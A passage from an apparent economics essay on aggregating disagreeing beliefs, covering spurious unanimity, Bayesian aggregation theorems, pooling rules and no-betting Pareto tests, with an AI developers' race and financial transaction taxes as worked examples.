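Mongin named this kind of agreement in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country dislikes the old way of life and wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to sweep that life away. The other group values the old way of life and wants the bridge because it expects a little more convenience and no threat to tradition. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Everyone does, but Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat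 this agreement as a reason to build it. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Unanimous support for a rule can arise the same way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of a constitutional amendment all favour deciding it by a two-thirds majority, because each side believes more than two thirds of voters share its view.

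Mongin argues that an observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer may rely on people's reasons for their preferences, but when those reasons contradict each other, they don't support any particular conclusion. The observer may still decide the bridge is a good idea, but only by judging which group is right. The same is true of a race. But if A and B agreed on a risk of 2%, racing would total 86, and a judge could favour it without a view on who would win. The rivals' own reasons would still contradict each other, but the judge wouldn't be relying on them.

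This argument holds even if everyone is rational, and Mongin extends it to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and help the poor, but one group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second. He thinks their joint support is still spurious. That is harder to accept, because political coalitions often form this way and their members need not be wrong about any fact.

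### Why a planner can't average and respect every agreement

A planner who sets aside what the rivals want still needs a probability. Mongin complains that writers who favour the ex post criterion don't say how to find one, beyond advising that all relevant information be considered. An obvious proposal is to average the rivals' probabilities. In the variant above, the average of A's 70% and B's 30% is 50%, which makes the race worth 35.5 to each rival, so the planner would choose pacing. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described the same conflict for a panel of experts, who might all prefer one option while their average probabilities and values favoured another. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

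Two theorems show that the conflict is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group that forms its probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its values only from its members' values. The group must accept any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an option when every member expects another to be better. They prove that the group can meet these requirements only by copying one member's probabilities, which economists call a dictatorship.

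In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993) studies a planner who, like everyone else, must follow expected utility theory. If people's probabilities or utilities are sufficiently independent, a planner who is indifferent whenever everyone else is must copy a single person in some respect. If the planner must also favour every change that somebody wants and nobody opposes, it is generally impossible to meet all the requirements.

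Two private bets, a simplified illustration that comes from neither paper, show why. Suppose A and B each give themselves a 70% chance of winning. A planner gives A's interests weight a and B's interests weight b, and thinks A will win with probability q. A catastrophe cancels any bet.

1. A can take a bet that pays it 3 if A wins and costs it 7 if B wins. A expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so it is indifferent. The bet doesn't affect B.
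2. A planner who respects unanimity must be indifferent too. The planner values the bet at a(10q − 7), which is zero only if q is 70% or a is zero.
3. B can take the mirror image, which pays B 3 if B wins and costs it 7 if A wins. The planner values this bet at b(3 − 10q), which is zero only if q is 30% or b is zero.
4. Because q can't be both 70% and 30%, either a or b must be zero, and the planner ignores one of the rivals.

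A planner who averages the rivals' probabilities and sets q at 50% would value A's bet at −2a, even though A is indifferent and nobody else is involved. The argument depends on being able to change one rival's payoff without changing the other's, and the theorems need a similar assumption.

Letting people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure might avoid this result. Suppose each person accepts a change only if it looks good under every probability they find plausible. A 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues shows that a planner can then respect everyone as long as the ranges overlap. If A found anything from 1% to 6% plausible and B anything from 4% to 20%, the planner could use the range from 4% to 6%. That whole range is above 3.2%, so the planner would prefer equal pacing.

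*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* shows that this escape fails if the rivals' best guesses differ even slightly. In its model, each person attaches a degree of doubt to every probability, with zero for their best guess, and accepts a change unless some probability implies an expected loss greater than the doubt attached to it. The planner must doubt each probability at least as much as every person who counts does, after adjusting for that person's weight. Otherwise, the planner would reject some change that affects only one person and that the person would accept. But the planner must also have a best guess, with zero doubt, so everyone who counts must share it. If A's best guess is 1% and B's is 20%, the planner has to ignore one of them, even if their ranges overlap.

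### Averaging where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues keep the averages but weaken the requirement that society follow unanimous preferences. They call an alternative a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, but it need not follow a unanimous preference that involves disputed probabilities. Under this condition, society's utility and probabilities must each be a weighted sum of the individuals' own. Conversely, any planner who averages in this way satisfies the condition.

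The result for utilities comes from an older theorem by John Harsanyi about people who agree on all probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events can be divided as finely as needed, so they can build any ordinary lottery from events whose probabilities nobody disputes. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to those lotteries.

The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition applies only to choices on which beliefs already agree. The proof starts with an event that every individual considers 50% likely. If society thought the event more likely, it would prefer a bet that gives its preferred outcome if the event happens and a worse outcome if it doesn't to a bet with the outcomes reversed. But every individual would be indifferent between the two bets, so society's preference would violate the condition. Society must therefore also consider the event 50% likely.

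Next, suppose A gives each of two events a probability of 10% and B gives each of them 30%, but society gives 15% to the first and 20% to the second. The probability that the second event doesn't happen is then 90% for A, 70% for B and 80% for society. Because events are finely divisible, there is another event whose probability, for each of them, is halfway between this probability and that of the first event. A and B both put this new event at 50%, while society puts it at 47.5%, which the previous step ruled out. So society's probability for an event can depend only on the individuals' probabilities for it. The same divisibility makes the relationship linear. The weights add up to one because everybody gives probability one to an event that is certain to happen.

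This theorem avoids the earlier impossibility. The private bets in that argument depend on who wins, which A and B dispute, so the planner no longer has to be indifferent to them. But A's bet affects only A, and there is nothing spurious about letting A take it. The condition that stops the duellists' agreement from counting also lets a planner override gambles people make with their own money.

Shared beliefs can also mislead. In an example from Mongin's 2015 paper, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, look at it and put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other ball is probably black. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. If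 10% of the balls are white, each person would put the probability of an even total at 10%, and any average of their estimates would also be 10%, although the total is certain to be even.

The same thing can happen with rare dangers. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that people fail to see that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose two developers start from a 1% risk and each privately finds independent evidence that raises the odds tenfold. Each would estimate 9.2%, as would a planner who averaged their estimates, but the combined evidence implies about 50%. Averaging therefore makes more sense for A and B, who have exchanged estimates and still disagree, than for rivals who keep their safety research secret.

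Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes a further problem, which he calls indirectly spurious unanimity: people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. Suppose each rival believes that its own system is harmless but that the other's has a one-in-six chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first. If each gives the other a 30% chance of coming first, both put the risk at 5%. A judge who averaged their beliefs about who will come first and how dangerous each system is would give each rival an even chance of coming first and each system a one-in-twelve chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which makes the risk 8.3%. To avoid such cases, Dietrich requires society to respect unanimous indifference only when people share all their beliefs.

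### The weight on the frightened rival

In the original running example, A estimates the risk at 1% and B at 20%. If the judge gives B's estimate a weight of w and A's the rest, the averaged risk is 1% + 19% × w. This exceeds the 3.2% threshold when w is above 2.2/19, or about 11.6%. The judge would therefore prefer equal pacing unless they trusted A's estimate at least about eight times as much as B's.

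Many people who think A is probably right would still find it hard to put less than 11.6% weight on B's estimate, which is a serious argument against this race. This threshold falls as the stakes rise. If each rival lost 400 instead of 200 in a catastrophe, a weight of about 4% on B's estimate would be enough to reject the race.

A judge who averages the estimates still has to take a side. One who gives B's estimate less than 11.6% of the weight reaches A's verdict, and one who gives it more reaches B's. The disagreement about the risk becomes a disagreement about the weights, and the 2004 theorem requires only that the weights on beliefs add up to one. Without further conditions, it even allows a weight of zero, although Gilboa and colleagues hoped their result would discourage rulers from ignoring minorities.

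### Linear and geometric averages

The verdict also depends on which average the judge uses. The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues supports a linear average, which adds up the weighted probabilities. A geometric average combines odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that, with equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of the product of the two sets of odds. A puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 99 and B puts them at 20 to 80, so the combined odds are about 0.05, or a probability of 4.8%, compared with 10.5% under the linear average. With unequal weights, the judge takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds.

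| Weight on B's estimate | Linear average risk | Racing total | Geometric average risk | Racing total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 81.5 | 1.4% | 89.1 |
| 25% | 5.8% | 67.3 | 2.2% | 85.0 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 43.5 | 4.8% | 72.1 |

The total payoff from pacing is 80 in every case. If B's estimate gets 25% of the weight, a judge who uses the linear average of the two estimates rejects the race, while one who uses the geometric average approves it. The geometric average exceeds 3.2%, the threshold for rejecting the race, only when B's estimate gets more than about 36.9% of the weight.

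Dietrich argues for the geometric average because it stays consistent as people learn from evidence. In his version of the duel, the second man might have a better weapon and, unlike the first, doesn't mind dying. A planner who averages values and beliefs linearly opposes the duel at first. Then everyone learns that the second man has no better weapon. If the planner updates the group's old probabilities, the duel is worth about 0.08 and should go ahead, but if the two men update their own probabilities and the planner averages those, it is worth about −0.19 and shouldn't. With geometric averaging, the duel is worth about 0.01 in either order, so it should go ahead. Dietrich proves that, with at least three possible states of the world, geometric averaging is the only way of combining beliefs that meets his weak unanimity condition, changes smoothly and remains consistent as evidence arrives.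 This consistency matters in an AI race because evidence about the danger would keep arriving while the judge was deciding.

The main argument for the linear average is that it doesn't depend on how finely the judge divides the possibilities. In the variant where both rivals put the risk at 5% and each expects to win, the judge could list three outcomes: catastrophe, a win for A and a win for B. Averaging each outcome geometrically and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a risk of about 5.4%, while the linear average stays at the 5% both rivals hold. Pettigrew (2017) surveys the arguments in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* and finds that each method succeeds where the other fails. He has also argued for linear averaging on the grounds of accuracy.

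### Who could set the weights

The weights on the rivals' estimates need not match the weights on their interests. A judge may care equally about what happens to A and B but trust one of them more about the risk. In ordinary forecasting, that trust would depend on past accuracy. *Every pooling rule has its world* gives an exact correction for someone who overstates or understates the log odds by a known factor, but nobody knows that factor for forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

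The rivals would struggle to agree on the weights. Once A knew both estimates, it would oppose giving B's estimate a weight above 11.6%, because A wants the race, and B would insist on more. They might find it easier to agree on a rule before either had made an estimate. Equal weights would then be a natural choice, and in this example they reject the race with either kind of average. But if A's estimate were 0.3%, equal weights would give a linear average of about 10% and a geometric average of 2.7%, and only the linear average would reject the race.

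A rule fixed in advance would also give the rivals a reason to misreport their estimates. Suppose the judge averages linearly and gives B's estimate a weight of 5%. If B honestly reports 20%, the average is about 2% and the judge allows the race. If B claims 50% instead, the average rises to about 3.5% and the judge rejects it. With a geometric average, A could bring the combined risk to zero by claiming that catastrophe was impossible. This would work against any estimate from B except certainty of catastrophe, in which case the formula gives no answer.

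## The oil bet, the start-up and the shared-belief test

A judge who doesn't want to weight the rivals' estimates can use a weaker test. It requires that both rivals want a change, and that both would still want it if they shared at least one particular estimate. Gilboa and colleagues proposed this test in their 2014 paper. They based it on the fruit trade and the oil bet described earlier, and on a third trade whose parties disagree about the odds but would trade even if they agreed.

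In the third trade, a computer scientist called Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million to start. It will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Agnes puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts it at 30%. He cares only about his average return, so he supplies the $1 million in exchange for half the profit. He gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. If s is the probability of success, his expected gain in millions of dollars is:

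4.5s − (1 − s) = 5.5s − 1

Gayer and colleagues, who use the same example, calculate that Barry gains whenever s is above roughly 18%. Agnes stakes no money, so she gains at any probability above zero. Both would therefore still sign if they shared Barry's estimate of 30% or Agnes's of 90%.

Ann puts the chance of expensive oil at two thirds, and Bill puts it at one third. Ann gains from the oil bet on average only if the chance is above one half, and Bill only if it is below. If both believed it was exactly one half, neither would expect to gain, and if a broker charged them a fee, at least one of them would expect to lose under any belief they might share. The fruit trade involves no uncertainty, so Alice and Bob both gain from it whatever they believe.

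A simpler rule would accept a trade as an improvement only when the parties actually hold the same beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reject that rule because it would exclude the start-up, where Barry takes a risk that Agnes can't afford. They object only to trades that depend on the parties' disagreement.

### The two conditions

The exact definition begins with who counts. A party is involved in a change if there is at least one state of the world in which that party isn't indifferent between the old option and the new one. Option x no-betting Pareto dominates option y if somebody is involved and two conditions hold:

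1. Every involved party strictly prefers x to y by its own beliefs.
2. There is a single probability distribution under which every involved party's expected utility is higher from x than from y.

Nobody has to hold the belief in the second condition, and it need not lie between the parties' actual beliefs. Any change that a party opposes fails the first condition, so the only effect of the second is to rule out some changes that all the parties want.

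Gayer and colleagues explain the idea with a mother whose two children want to trade. She can't tell which of them is wrong about the odds, but she can ask them for one consistent story that explains why both want the trade. Agnes and Barry could give her one, but Ann and Bill could not.

The second condition relies on the view, described earlier, that probabilities are neither measurable facts nor mere notation. Gilboa and colleagues picture people as statisticians with different models of the same process, whose true description nobody knows. Some or all of the models may be wrong, and evidence can lead people to change them. A shared belief is then a candidate for the truth. If a trade isn't good for everyone under any candidate, then it isn't good for everyone, whatever the truth is.

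They admit that people who know their estimates are unreliable might do better not to rely on a single probability, but they set this possibility aside to isolate the effect of disagreement. The possibility is harder to set aside for an AI catastrophe, because a developer has less evidence than someone forecasting the price of oil.

### Combined parties and the bookmaker

Two theorems describe the changes that meet the second condition. The first uses an imaginary person whose utility in each state is a weighted average of the parties' utilities. A suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every choice of weights, the change would make this person better off in at least one state.

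If Ann and Bill get equal weights, the combined person has $1 both before and after the bet, whether oil turns out expensive or cheap. The bet never makes this person better off, so no shared belief can justify it. But if Agnes's company succeeds, she and Barry both gain, and so does every combination of the two. The weights can represent how much a judge cares about each party, or the probability someone assigns to being each party before learning which one they will be.

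The proof treats the second condition as a game. One player picks a state and an opponent picks a party. The first player wants that party's gain from the change to be large, and the opponent wants it to be small. A shared belief is a way for the first player to pick states at random so that the average gain is positive whichever party the opponent picks. By a standard theorem about such games, the first player can do this exactly when, for every set of weights the opponent could put on the parties, some state gives a positive weighted gain.

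The second theorem is about money, and assumes that everyone wants more of it and nobody likes risk for its own sake. If a bookmaker sees people agree to a change that fails the second condition, the bookmaker can design a bet that at least two of them would accept, provided the stakes are small enough and their wealth is certain to begin with. The bookmaker can also take a fee and profit for sure, without knowing anyone's exact beliefs. The bookmaker learns from the oil bet that Ann puts the chance of expensive oil above one half and Bill puts it below, and can exploit that difference. The bookmaker learns from the start-up only that Barry puts the chance of success above 18% and Agnes puts it above zero. Barry and Agnes might agree completely, so the bookmaker has no known disagreement to exploit.

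So no pure bet can pass the test. If people start with certain wealth, a change that only moves money between them can't raise everyone's average wealth under one shared belief. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* reports related findings from 2000 and 2009 about people who consider a range of probabilities plausible. If total wealth is the same in every state, it is efficient for everyone to bear no risk exactly when at least one belief is plausible to all of them.

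### A paid agreement to slow down

In the running example, A puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and refuses equal pacing. Suppose B offers A 8 from its half of the delayed prize, so that A gets 48 and B gets 32. This meets the first condition because both prefer the deal to the race, which A values at 45.5 and B at −2.

Under a shared estimate p, the race is worth 48 − 250p to each rival. A prefers 48 to that at any p above zero. B prefers 32 to it when 250p is more than 16, which means when p is above 6.4%. Any shared estimate above 6.4% therefore supports both choices, and the paid agreement no-betting Pareto dominates the race. The payoffs in each state show where the support comes from:

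| If they raced | A from racing | B from racing | A from paid pacing | B from paid pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A would win | 98 | −2 | 48 | 32 |
| B would win | −2 | 98 | 48 | 32 |
| Catastrophe | −202 | −202 | 48 | 32 |

If one rival would win the race, that rival loses from the agreement and the other gains. If racing would end in catastrophe, both gain more than 230 from the agreement. Every combination of A and B is better off in that state, so the second condition holds by the first theorem.

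The belief-neutral criterion still gives no verdict, because the side payment leaves the totals unchanged. The criterion requires the ranking to hold under every reasonable belief, and it doesn't hold under A's 1%. The no-betting test needs only one belief that would support a verdict if A and B both held it, and B's 20% is such a belief.

The two tests give the opposite results for the overconfident rivals in the previous section, who agree on a 5% risk but each give themselves a 70% chance of winning. Their race passes the no-betting test but fails the belief-neutral one.

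Gilboa and colleagues attribute the difference to what each judge is trying to do. Judges who use the belief-neutral criterion suspect that the parties' beliefs are mistaken, so they are willing to override the parties' preferences and condemn an outcome without naming one better alternative. Gilboa and colleagues are more cautious. They call an outcome dominated only if a single alternative dominates it, and they won't tell people that an alternative is better for them if their own beliefs imply otherwise.

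Gilboa and colleagues are, however, more permissive about the range of beliefs. When people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and all of them may be. Gilboa and colleagues compare each belief to a statistician's estimate, whose margin of error would normally extend beyond the estimates themselves. In their three-state example, Amy gains from a trade if the first state is more likely than the third, and Bruce gains if the second is more likely than the first. Both want the trade, and a shared belief that ranks the second state highest and the third lowest would support it for both. But Amy and Bruce each think the third state is at least as likely as the second, so no average of their beliefs gives that ranking. The no-betting test accepts their trade anyway. The paid agreement doesn't need a belief outside the range of those already held, since B's own estimate supports it.

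Both judges would have to decide whose preferences to count. A catastrophe would affect nearly everybody, so under the definition nearly everybody is involved and would have to prefer the paid agreement by their own estimate. A seriously ill person who shares A's view of the risk but hopes advanced AI will bring a cure in time might prefer the race, and that one objection would make the agreement fail the test. Counting only A and B makes the test usable but leaves everyone else out.

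### Why the second condition screens out so little

Any paid agreement that both rivals accept, not only the split of 48 and 32, would still be acceptable to both if they shared B's estimate. Both have the same payoffs from a race with a given risk, and the race looks worse to both as the risk rises. An agreement that A accepts while optimistic would therefore appeal to A even more if A shared B's fears. When the rivals disagree only about the probability of catastrophe, any agreement that meets the first condition also meets the second.

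Gilboa and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Suppose two people want to make a bet that fails the test, and somebody adds a state to the model in which the bet brings everyone eternal bliss. Neither bettor thinks this state is possible. But if both held a belief that gave it enough probability, both would accept the bet, so the bet now passes. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a judge must choose carefully which states to include. Restricting shared beliefs to averages of the parties' actual beliefs would prevent this manipulation, because every average gives the added state a probability of zero.

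Neither remedy changes the result for the race, because both rivals think a catastrophe is possible and nobody could honestly leave it out of a model of the race. The shared-belief condition still doesn't limit how likely the shared belief can make a catastrophe. An agreement that helped both rivals only in a catastrophe, and harmed both otherwise, could meet the condition with a shared belief that puts the risk at 99%. Only the first condition protects against this, because it requires A to want the agreement at A's own estimate of 1%.

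Some agreements between racing rivals fail the shared-belief test. Suppose the overconfident rivals kept racing and bet 10 on which would win, with the bet cancelled if there is a catastrophe. Each would expect to gain 3.8. But a combined person with equal weights would gain nothing in any state, so no shared belief could support the bet. The second condition rules out wagers on who will win, but it doesn't determine how dangerous the race is.

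Some payments to race would also pass the test. Suppose A puts the risk at 0.5% and B at 3.5%, and they are already pacing equally, which gives them 40 each. A values the race at 46.75 and B values it at 39.25. If A paid B 1 to resume racing, both would expect to gain, whether each used their own estimate or both used A's. The race with the payment would therefore no-betting Pareto dominate equal pacing, although B thinks the race is too dangerous without the payment.

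Which of the two deals is possible depends on the average of the estimates. By their own beliefs, the rivals value the race at a total of 96 − 250(pA + pB), where pA is A's estimate and pB is B's. Some division of the 80 from pacing will satisfy both only if this total is below 80, which means the average of pA and pB must be above 3.2%. A judge who gives the two estimates equal weight would use the same threshold. In this example, a judge who allows side payments to avoid choosing weights therefore reaches the same verdict as one who chooses equal weights.

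When people's decisions are unrelated, the second condition can instead be too strict. Crès and Tvede point out that their package of two separate insurance deals fails it, because there is no single belief under which both Ann and Bill would be satisfied with the package. They compare this with religious observance. No single probability that God exists explains why some people observe religious rules and others don't, but few people would think the state should therefore intervene. A and B's decisions, by contrast, concern the same danger.

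### Requiring good faith

Gayer and colleagues propose the stricter test that Ann's father held her to, which they call unanimity Pareto dominance. The change must be better for every party involved, judged both by that party's own beliefs and by the beliefs of each of the others.

They illustrate the difference with Ada, another entrepreneur, who must work about 16 hours a day for three years to make her company succeed. She thinks the chance of success is 90%, while her investor, Babbage, thinks it is 30%. That is high enough to justify his investment, but he doesn't think it justifies her three years of work. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would sign if they believed the chance was 90%. It can fail the unanimity test because Babbage would advise his own daughter against taking it.

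In the paid agreement, A is in Babbage's position. By A's 1% estimate of the risk, B gives up a race worth 45.5 in exchange for 32, and so loses 13.5. The agreement fails the unanimity test, and so would any other division, because at a 1% risk the race is worth 91 in total and pacing yields only 80 to divide. A division can pass only if the lower of the two estimates is above 3.2%. The race can be inefficient under the belief-neutral criterion only if the same condition holds.

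A is not obviously acting in bad faith. Ann's father told her to warn Bill that he was making a mistake, but B already knows A's estimate and has rejected it. Although the unanimity test is a demanding standard for A's conscience, a judge who used it to block the payment and protect B from overpaying would let the race continue, which B estimates is 34 worse for B than the agreement.

It does have one advantage when people negotiate in stages. If one change passes and then a second does, the two together also pass. No-betting dominance can fail to have this property. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two people, each certain of a different state. They first accept a change that both would favor if they shared a probability between 1/3 and 2/5 for the first state, and then a change that would need a shared probability between 3/5 and 2/3. The combined effect is an even bet of 4, which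 they would not both favor under any shared belief.

They also prove that no such chain can lead from certain wealth to a bet if each step leaves the total in every state unchanged. That result wouldn't apply to negotiations over an AI race, because each limit on speed would change the total. Anyone judging a slowdown agreed in stages should therefore compare the final agreement with the original race, as well as each stage with the one before.

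### Keeping the odds the parties agree on

Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a test that falls between these two. Like the no-betting test, it requires that some shared belief support the change, but that belief must also match the parties' own probabilities wherever the parties agree.

His example is another pillow, which may contain feathers, polyester or goose down. Alice and Bob both put the chance of goose down at 10%. Alice gives feathers 10% and polyester 80%, and Bob does the reverse. If they find goose down, they resell the pillow for $150 and split both the proceeds and its $90 price, so each gains $30. If they find feathers, Alice pays Bob $10 and bears the whole $90. If they find polyester, Bob pays Alice $10 and bears the $90. Each therefore expects to gain $1:

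0.1 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 1

The bet passes the no-betting test because both would want it if they shared the belief that goose down has a 70% chance, feathers 20% and polyester 10%. But both put goose down at only 10%. At that probability they jointly expect to lose $75, and no division of the remaining 90% between feathers and polyester makes both of them want the bet. Qu argues that a judge overrides people's beliefs because those beliefs conflict, so the judge has no reason to replace a belief they share.

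The paid agreement passes this test. A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and a shared belief can keep those even odds while putting the risk at, say, 10%. The overconfident rivals' race fails the test. They agree about the danger itself, which both put at 5%, so the judge can no longer justify their race by supposing a 2% risk, and at 5% no shared estimate of who will win makes both prefer racing.

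The following table compares the tests. The oil bet includes a small broker's fee, and the last column concerns the overconfident rivals.

| Test | Oil bet | Start-up | Paid pacing instead of racing | Racing instead of equal pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-belief Pareto | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No-betting | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Belief-consistent | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
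| Unanimity | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Belief-neutral (equal weights) | Fails | Passes | No verdict | Fails |

The belief-consistent test seems the most useful of these for judging a deal between rivals, because it lets the rival that fears catastrophe pay for safety without approving a race that depends on each side expecting to win. However, the judge must know what the rivals believe. The test also relies on beliefs that they share, and two developers can share a risk estimate that is far too low. Gilboa and colleagues' test would allow for that mistake, but it would also let the overconfident rivals race.

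### Who gets paid

A judge can check for a shared belief without knowing what anyone actually believes. The judge needs to know only the parties' utilities and that all of them are willing to sign. Gilboa and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a definition that relies on beliefs invites people to misstate them. In the race, the rivals would instead have the chance to misrepresent their beliefs when they bargain with each other. *Diverse Beliefs* (2010) analyses a similar situation in financial markets, where traders may base their demands on beliefs they only pretend to hold.

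The less worried rival receives the payment. Suppose A really put the risk at 5%. It would value the race at 35.5 and would gladly accept 40 from equal pacing. By claiming to believe 1%, it could refuse anything below 45.5. Its behaviour wouldn't expose the lie, because A's best choice without an agreement is to go fast at either estimate.

B could try the same tactic. If B claimed 5% instead of its true 20%, it would claim to value the race at 35.5. Added to A's 45.5, that makes 81, more than the 80 available, so no division would satisfy both. The rivals would race, and B would expect −2 instead of 32. Each rival has a reason to understate its fear a little, but if both overdo it, they lose an agreement they both want.

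In ordinary bargaining, the party with less to gain from a deal also tends to get better terms, even when everyone is honest. But A's price depends on its estimate of a danger, and A can influence that estimate by choosing how hard to look for evidence. If A's safety research raised its estimate from 1% to 5% and B found out, the least A could credibly demand would fall from 45.5 to 35.5. A developer that expected to sell its restraint would have a reason to skip that research or keep the results secret.

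## Regulating bets in financial markets

Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed their criterion as a framework for regulating speculation in financial markets. A financial regulator has much the same problem as the judge of an AI race. Traders disagree about what a share will pay, and the regulator doesn't know who is right. Some trades are bets on that disagreement, while others spread risk usefully, and the regulator can't interview every trader to find out which are which. A small tax on every trade requires no interviews. Economists call this a Tobin tax, after James Tobin, who argued in 1972 for a tax on international transactions.

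Dávila (2020), in *Optimal Financial Transaction Taxes*, calculates how high a tax on financial trades should be. The planner in his model uses a single belief to evaluate everyone's welfare. He separates trades people make because their beliefs differ (non-fundamental) from trades they make for reasons such as reducing their risk (fundamental). He finds that, under some conditions, the best tax is the same whichever belief the planner uses.

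### Why the planner's belief cancels out

The following market is an invented, simplified version of Dávila's. Four investors own 40 shares between them. For each of them, the risk of holding x shares is as bad as losing x²/2 dollars. Two are bettors who start with 10 shares each. One expects a share to pay $102 next year and the other expects $98. The other two are hedgers who both expect $100, but one starts with 13 shares and the other with 7, so they want to even out their risk.

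Purchases equal sales at a price of $90. The optimistic bettor buys 2 shares from the pessimistic one, and the hedgers trade 3. Each investor stops trading when one more share is worth exactly $90 to them after allowing for its risk. Now suppose the buyer and the seller must each pay a tax on every share traded, and the planner returns the revenue to the investors.

| Tax per share, paid by each side | Shares the bettors trade | Shares the hedgers trade | Total cost of risk |
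|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | $204 |
| $1 | 1 | 2 | $202 |
| $2 | 0 | 1 | $204 |
| $3 or more | 0 | 0 | $209 |

A planner who expects a share to pay v dollars values everyone's holdings at 40v minus the total cost of risk. There are 40 shares whatever the tax is, so 40v is the same in every row and v doesn't affect which tax is best. The best tax is $1, or about 1.1% of the price. A tax high enough to stop all trade would be worse than no tax, because it would also stop people from hedging.

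Dávila's general formula sets the tax at half the difference between the average return that buyers expect and the average return that sellers expect. The averages give more weight to investors whose trading responds more strongly to the tax. In this market, the buyers expect payoffs of $102 and $100, and the sellers expect $98 and $100. The averages are $101 and $99, so the tax is $1. The formula depends on the investors' beliefs but not on the planner's.

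Some tax is worthwhile even if most trading is fundamental, as long as people's beliefs are unrelated to their other reasons for trading. A tax of 10 cents would reduce the bettors' cost of risk by 39 cents and raise the hedgers' by only 1 cent. The hedgers lose little because the last fraction of a share they trade is barely worth trading. If beliefs and other motives are related, the planner may prefer a subsidy. Dávila gives the example of workers who are too optimistic about their own employer. They should sell its shares to avoid losing both their job and their savings, but they sell too few, and a tax would make them sell even fewer.

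If everyone in the market were a bettor, the planner would want to end all trading. Dávila suggests this may help explain why many places heavily tax or ban casino gambling and betting on horses.

All four investors would oppose the $1 tax. Even if the planner refunded what each had paid, each would think the tax had left them 50 cents worse off, while the planner would count a total gain of $2. The tax therefore fails the no-betting test, which no change can pass if the people involved oppose it. Dávila accepts that his approach is paternalistic, but it doesn't require the planner to know more than the investors about what a share will pay.

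The planner's belief cancels out only if the supply of shares is fixed and the planner isn't using the tax to redistribute money. If the planner cared more about the optimistic bettor than the pessimistic one, the planner's belief would matter, because the tax leaves the optimist with fewer shares. It also matters if people value an extra dollar differently in good years and bad ones, although Dávila shows that his simpler formula is still a good approximation when the risks are small compared with what investors can bear.

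### When disagreement changes what gets built

Companies often invest more when their share price is high, so a tax that changes the price can also change how much they build. Suppose a tax slightly lowers a company's share price, and the company cancels an expansion that would have cost $90 and created one more share. Holding that share would also have added about $10 to the total cost of risk, bringing the full cost to about $100. Cancelling the expansion is therefore a loss of about $5 to a planner who expects the share to pay $105, but a gain of about $5 to one who expects it to pay $95.

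Dávila reaches the same conclusion when he extends his model to include production. The best tax then generally depends on the planner's belief. If the planner adopts the investors' average belief, which is $100 in this market, production gives no further reason to tax trading. The planner could also control total investment with a separate policy and set the trading tax as before, but would then need a belief to decide how much investment to allow.

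Disagreement can also distort saving. In the oil bet, Ann and Bill each expect to have $1.33 in a year, or $2.67 together, but there will be only $2. If they spend more today because they expect to be richer, they will save too little whatever happens to the price of oil. This is only an illustration, but Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2022) find in *Distortions and Efficiency in Production Economies with Heterogeneous Beliefs* that disagreement can significantly distort total saving in economies with production. They suggest this may be related to the puzzle of why people save so little, and mention taxes or subsidies on investment as possible remedies.

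In *Efficiency and Distortions in a Production Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2015), an earlier version of their work, Walden and Heyerdahl-Larsen consider a planner who doesn't know which of several reasonable beliefs is correct. They call an outcome inefficient if the planner can improve it without deciding which belief is correct. They show that when people disagree, the outcome of a competitive market is always inefficient in this sense.

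The planner may still not know what to build. Suppose Ann and Bill jointly own a fund and must divide it between oil wells, which pay only if oil is expensive, and delivery trucks, which pay only if it is cheap. They will share the proceeds equally, and each one's satisfaction is the square root of what they receive. If the chance of expensive oil is two thirds, as Ann thinks, they should put 80% of the fund into wells. If it is one third, as Bill thinks, they should put in 20%. To divide the fund, a planner has to decide who is right about oil, which isn't necessary for objecting to their bet.

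*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) uses another criterion to compare restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs. According to Dávila, its planner judges welfare by the worst case among a set of possible beliefs. In the running example, the worst case is B's 20%, at which racing totals −4 and pacing totals 80. A planner who followed this rule would always reach a verdict, but only by adopting the more pessimistic rival's belief.

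### Two harmless trades that make a bet

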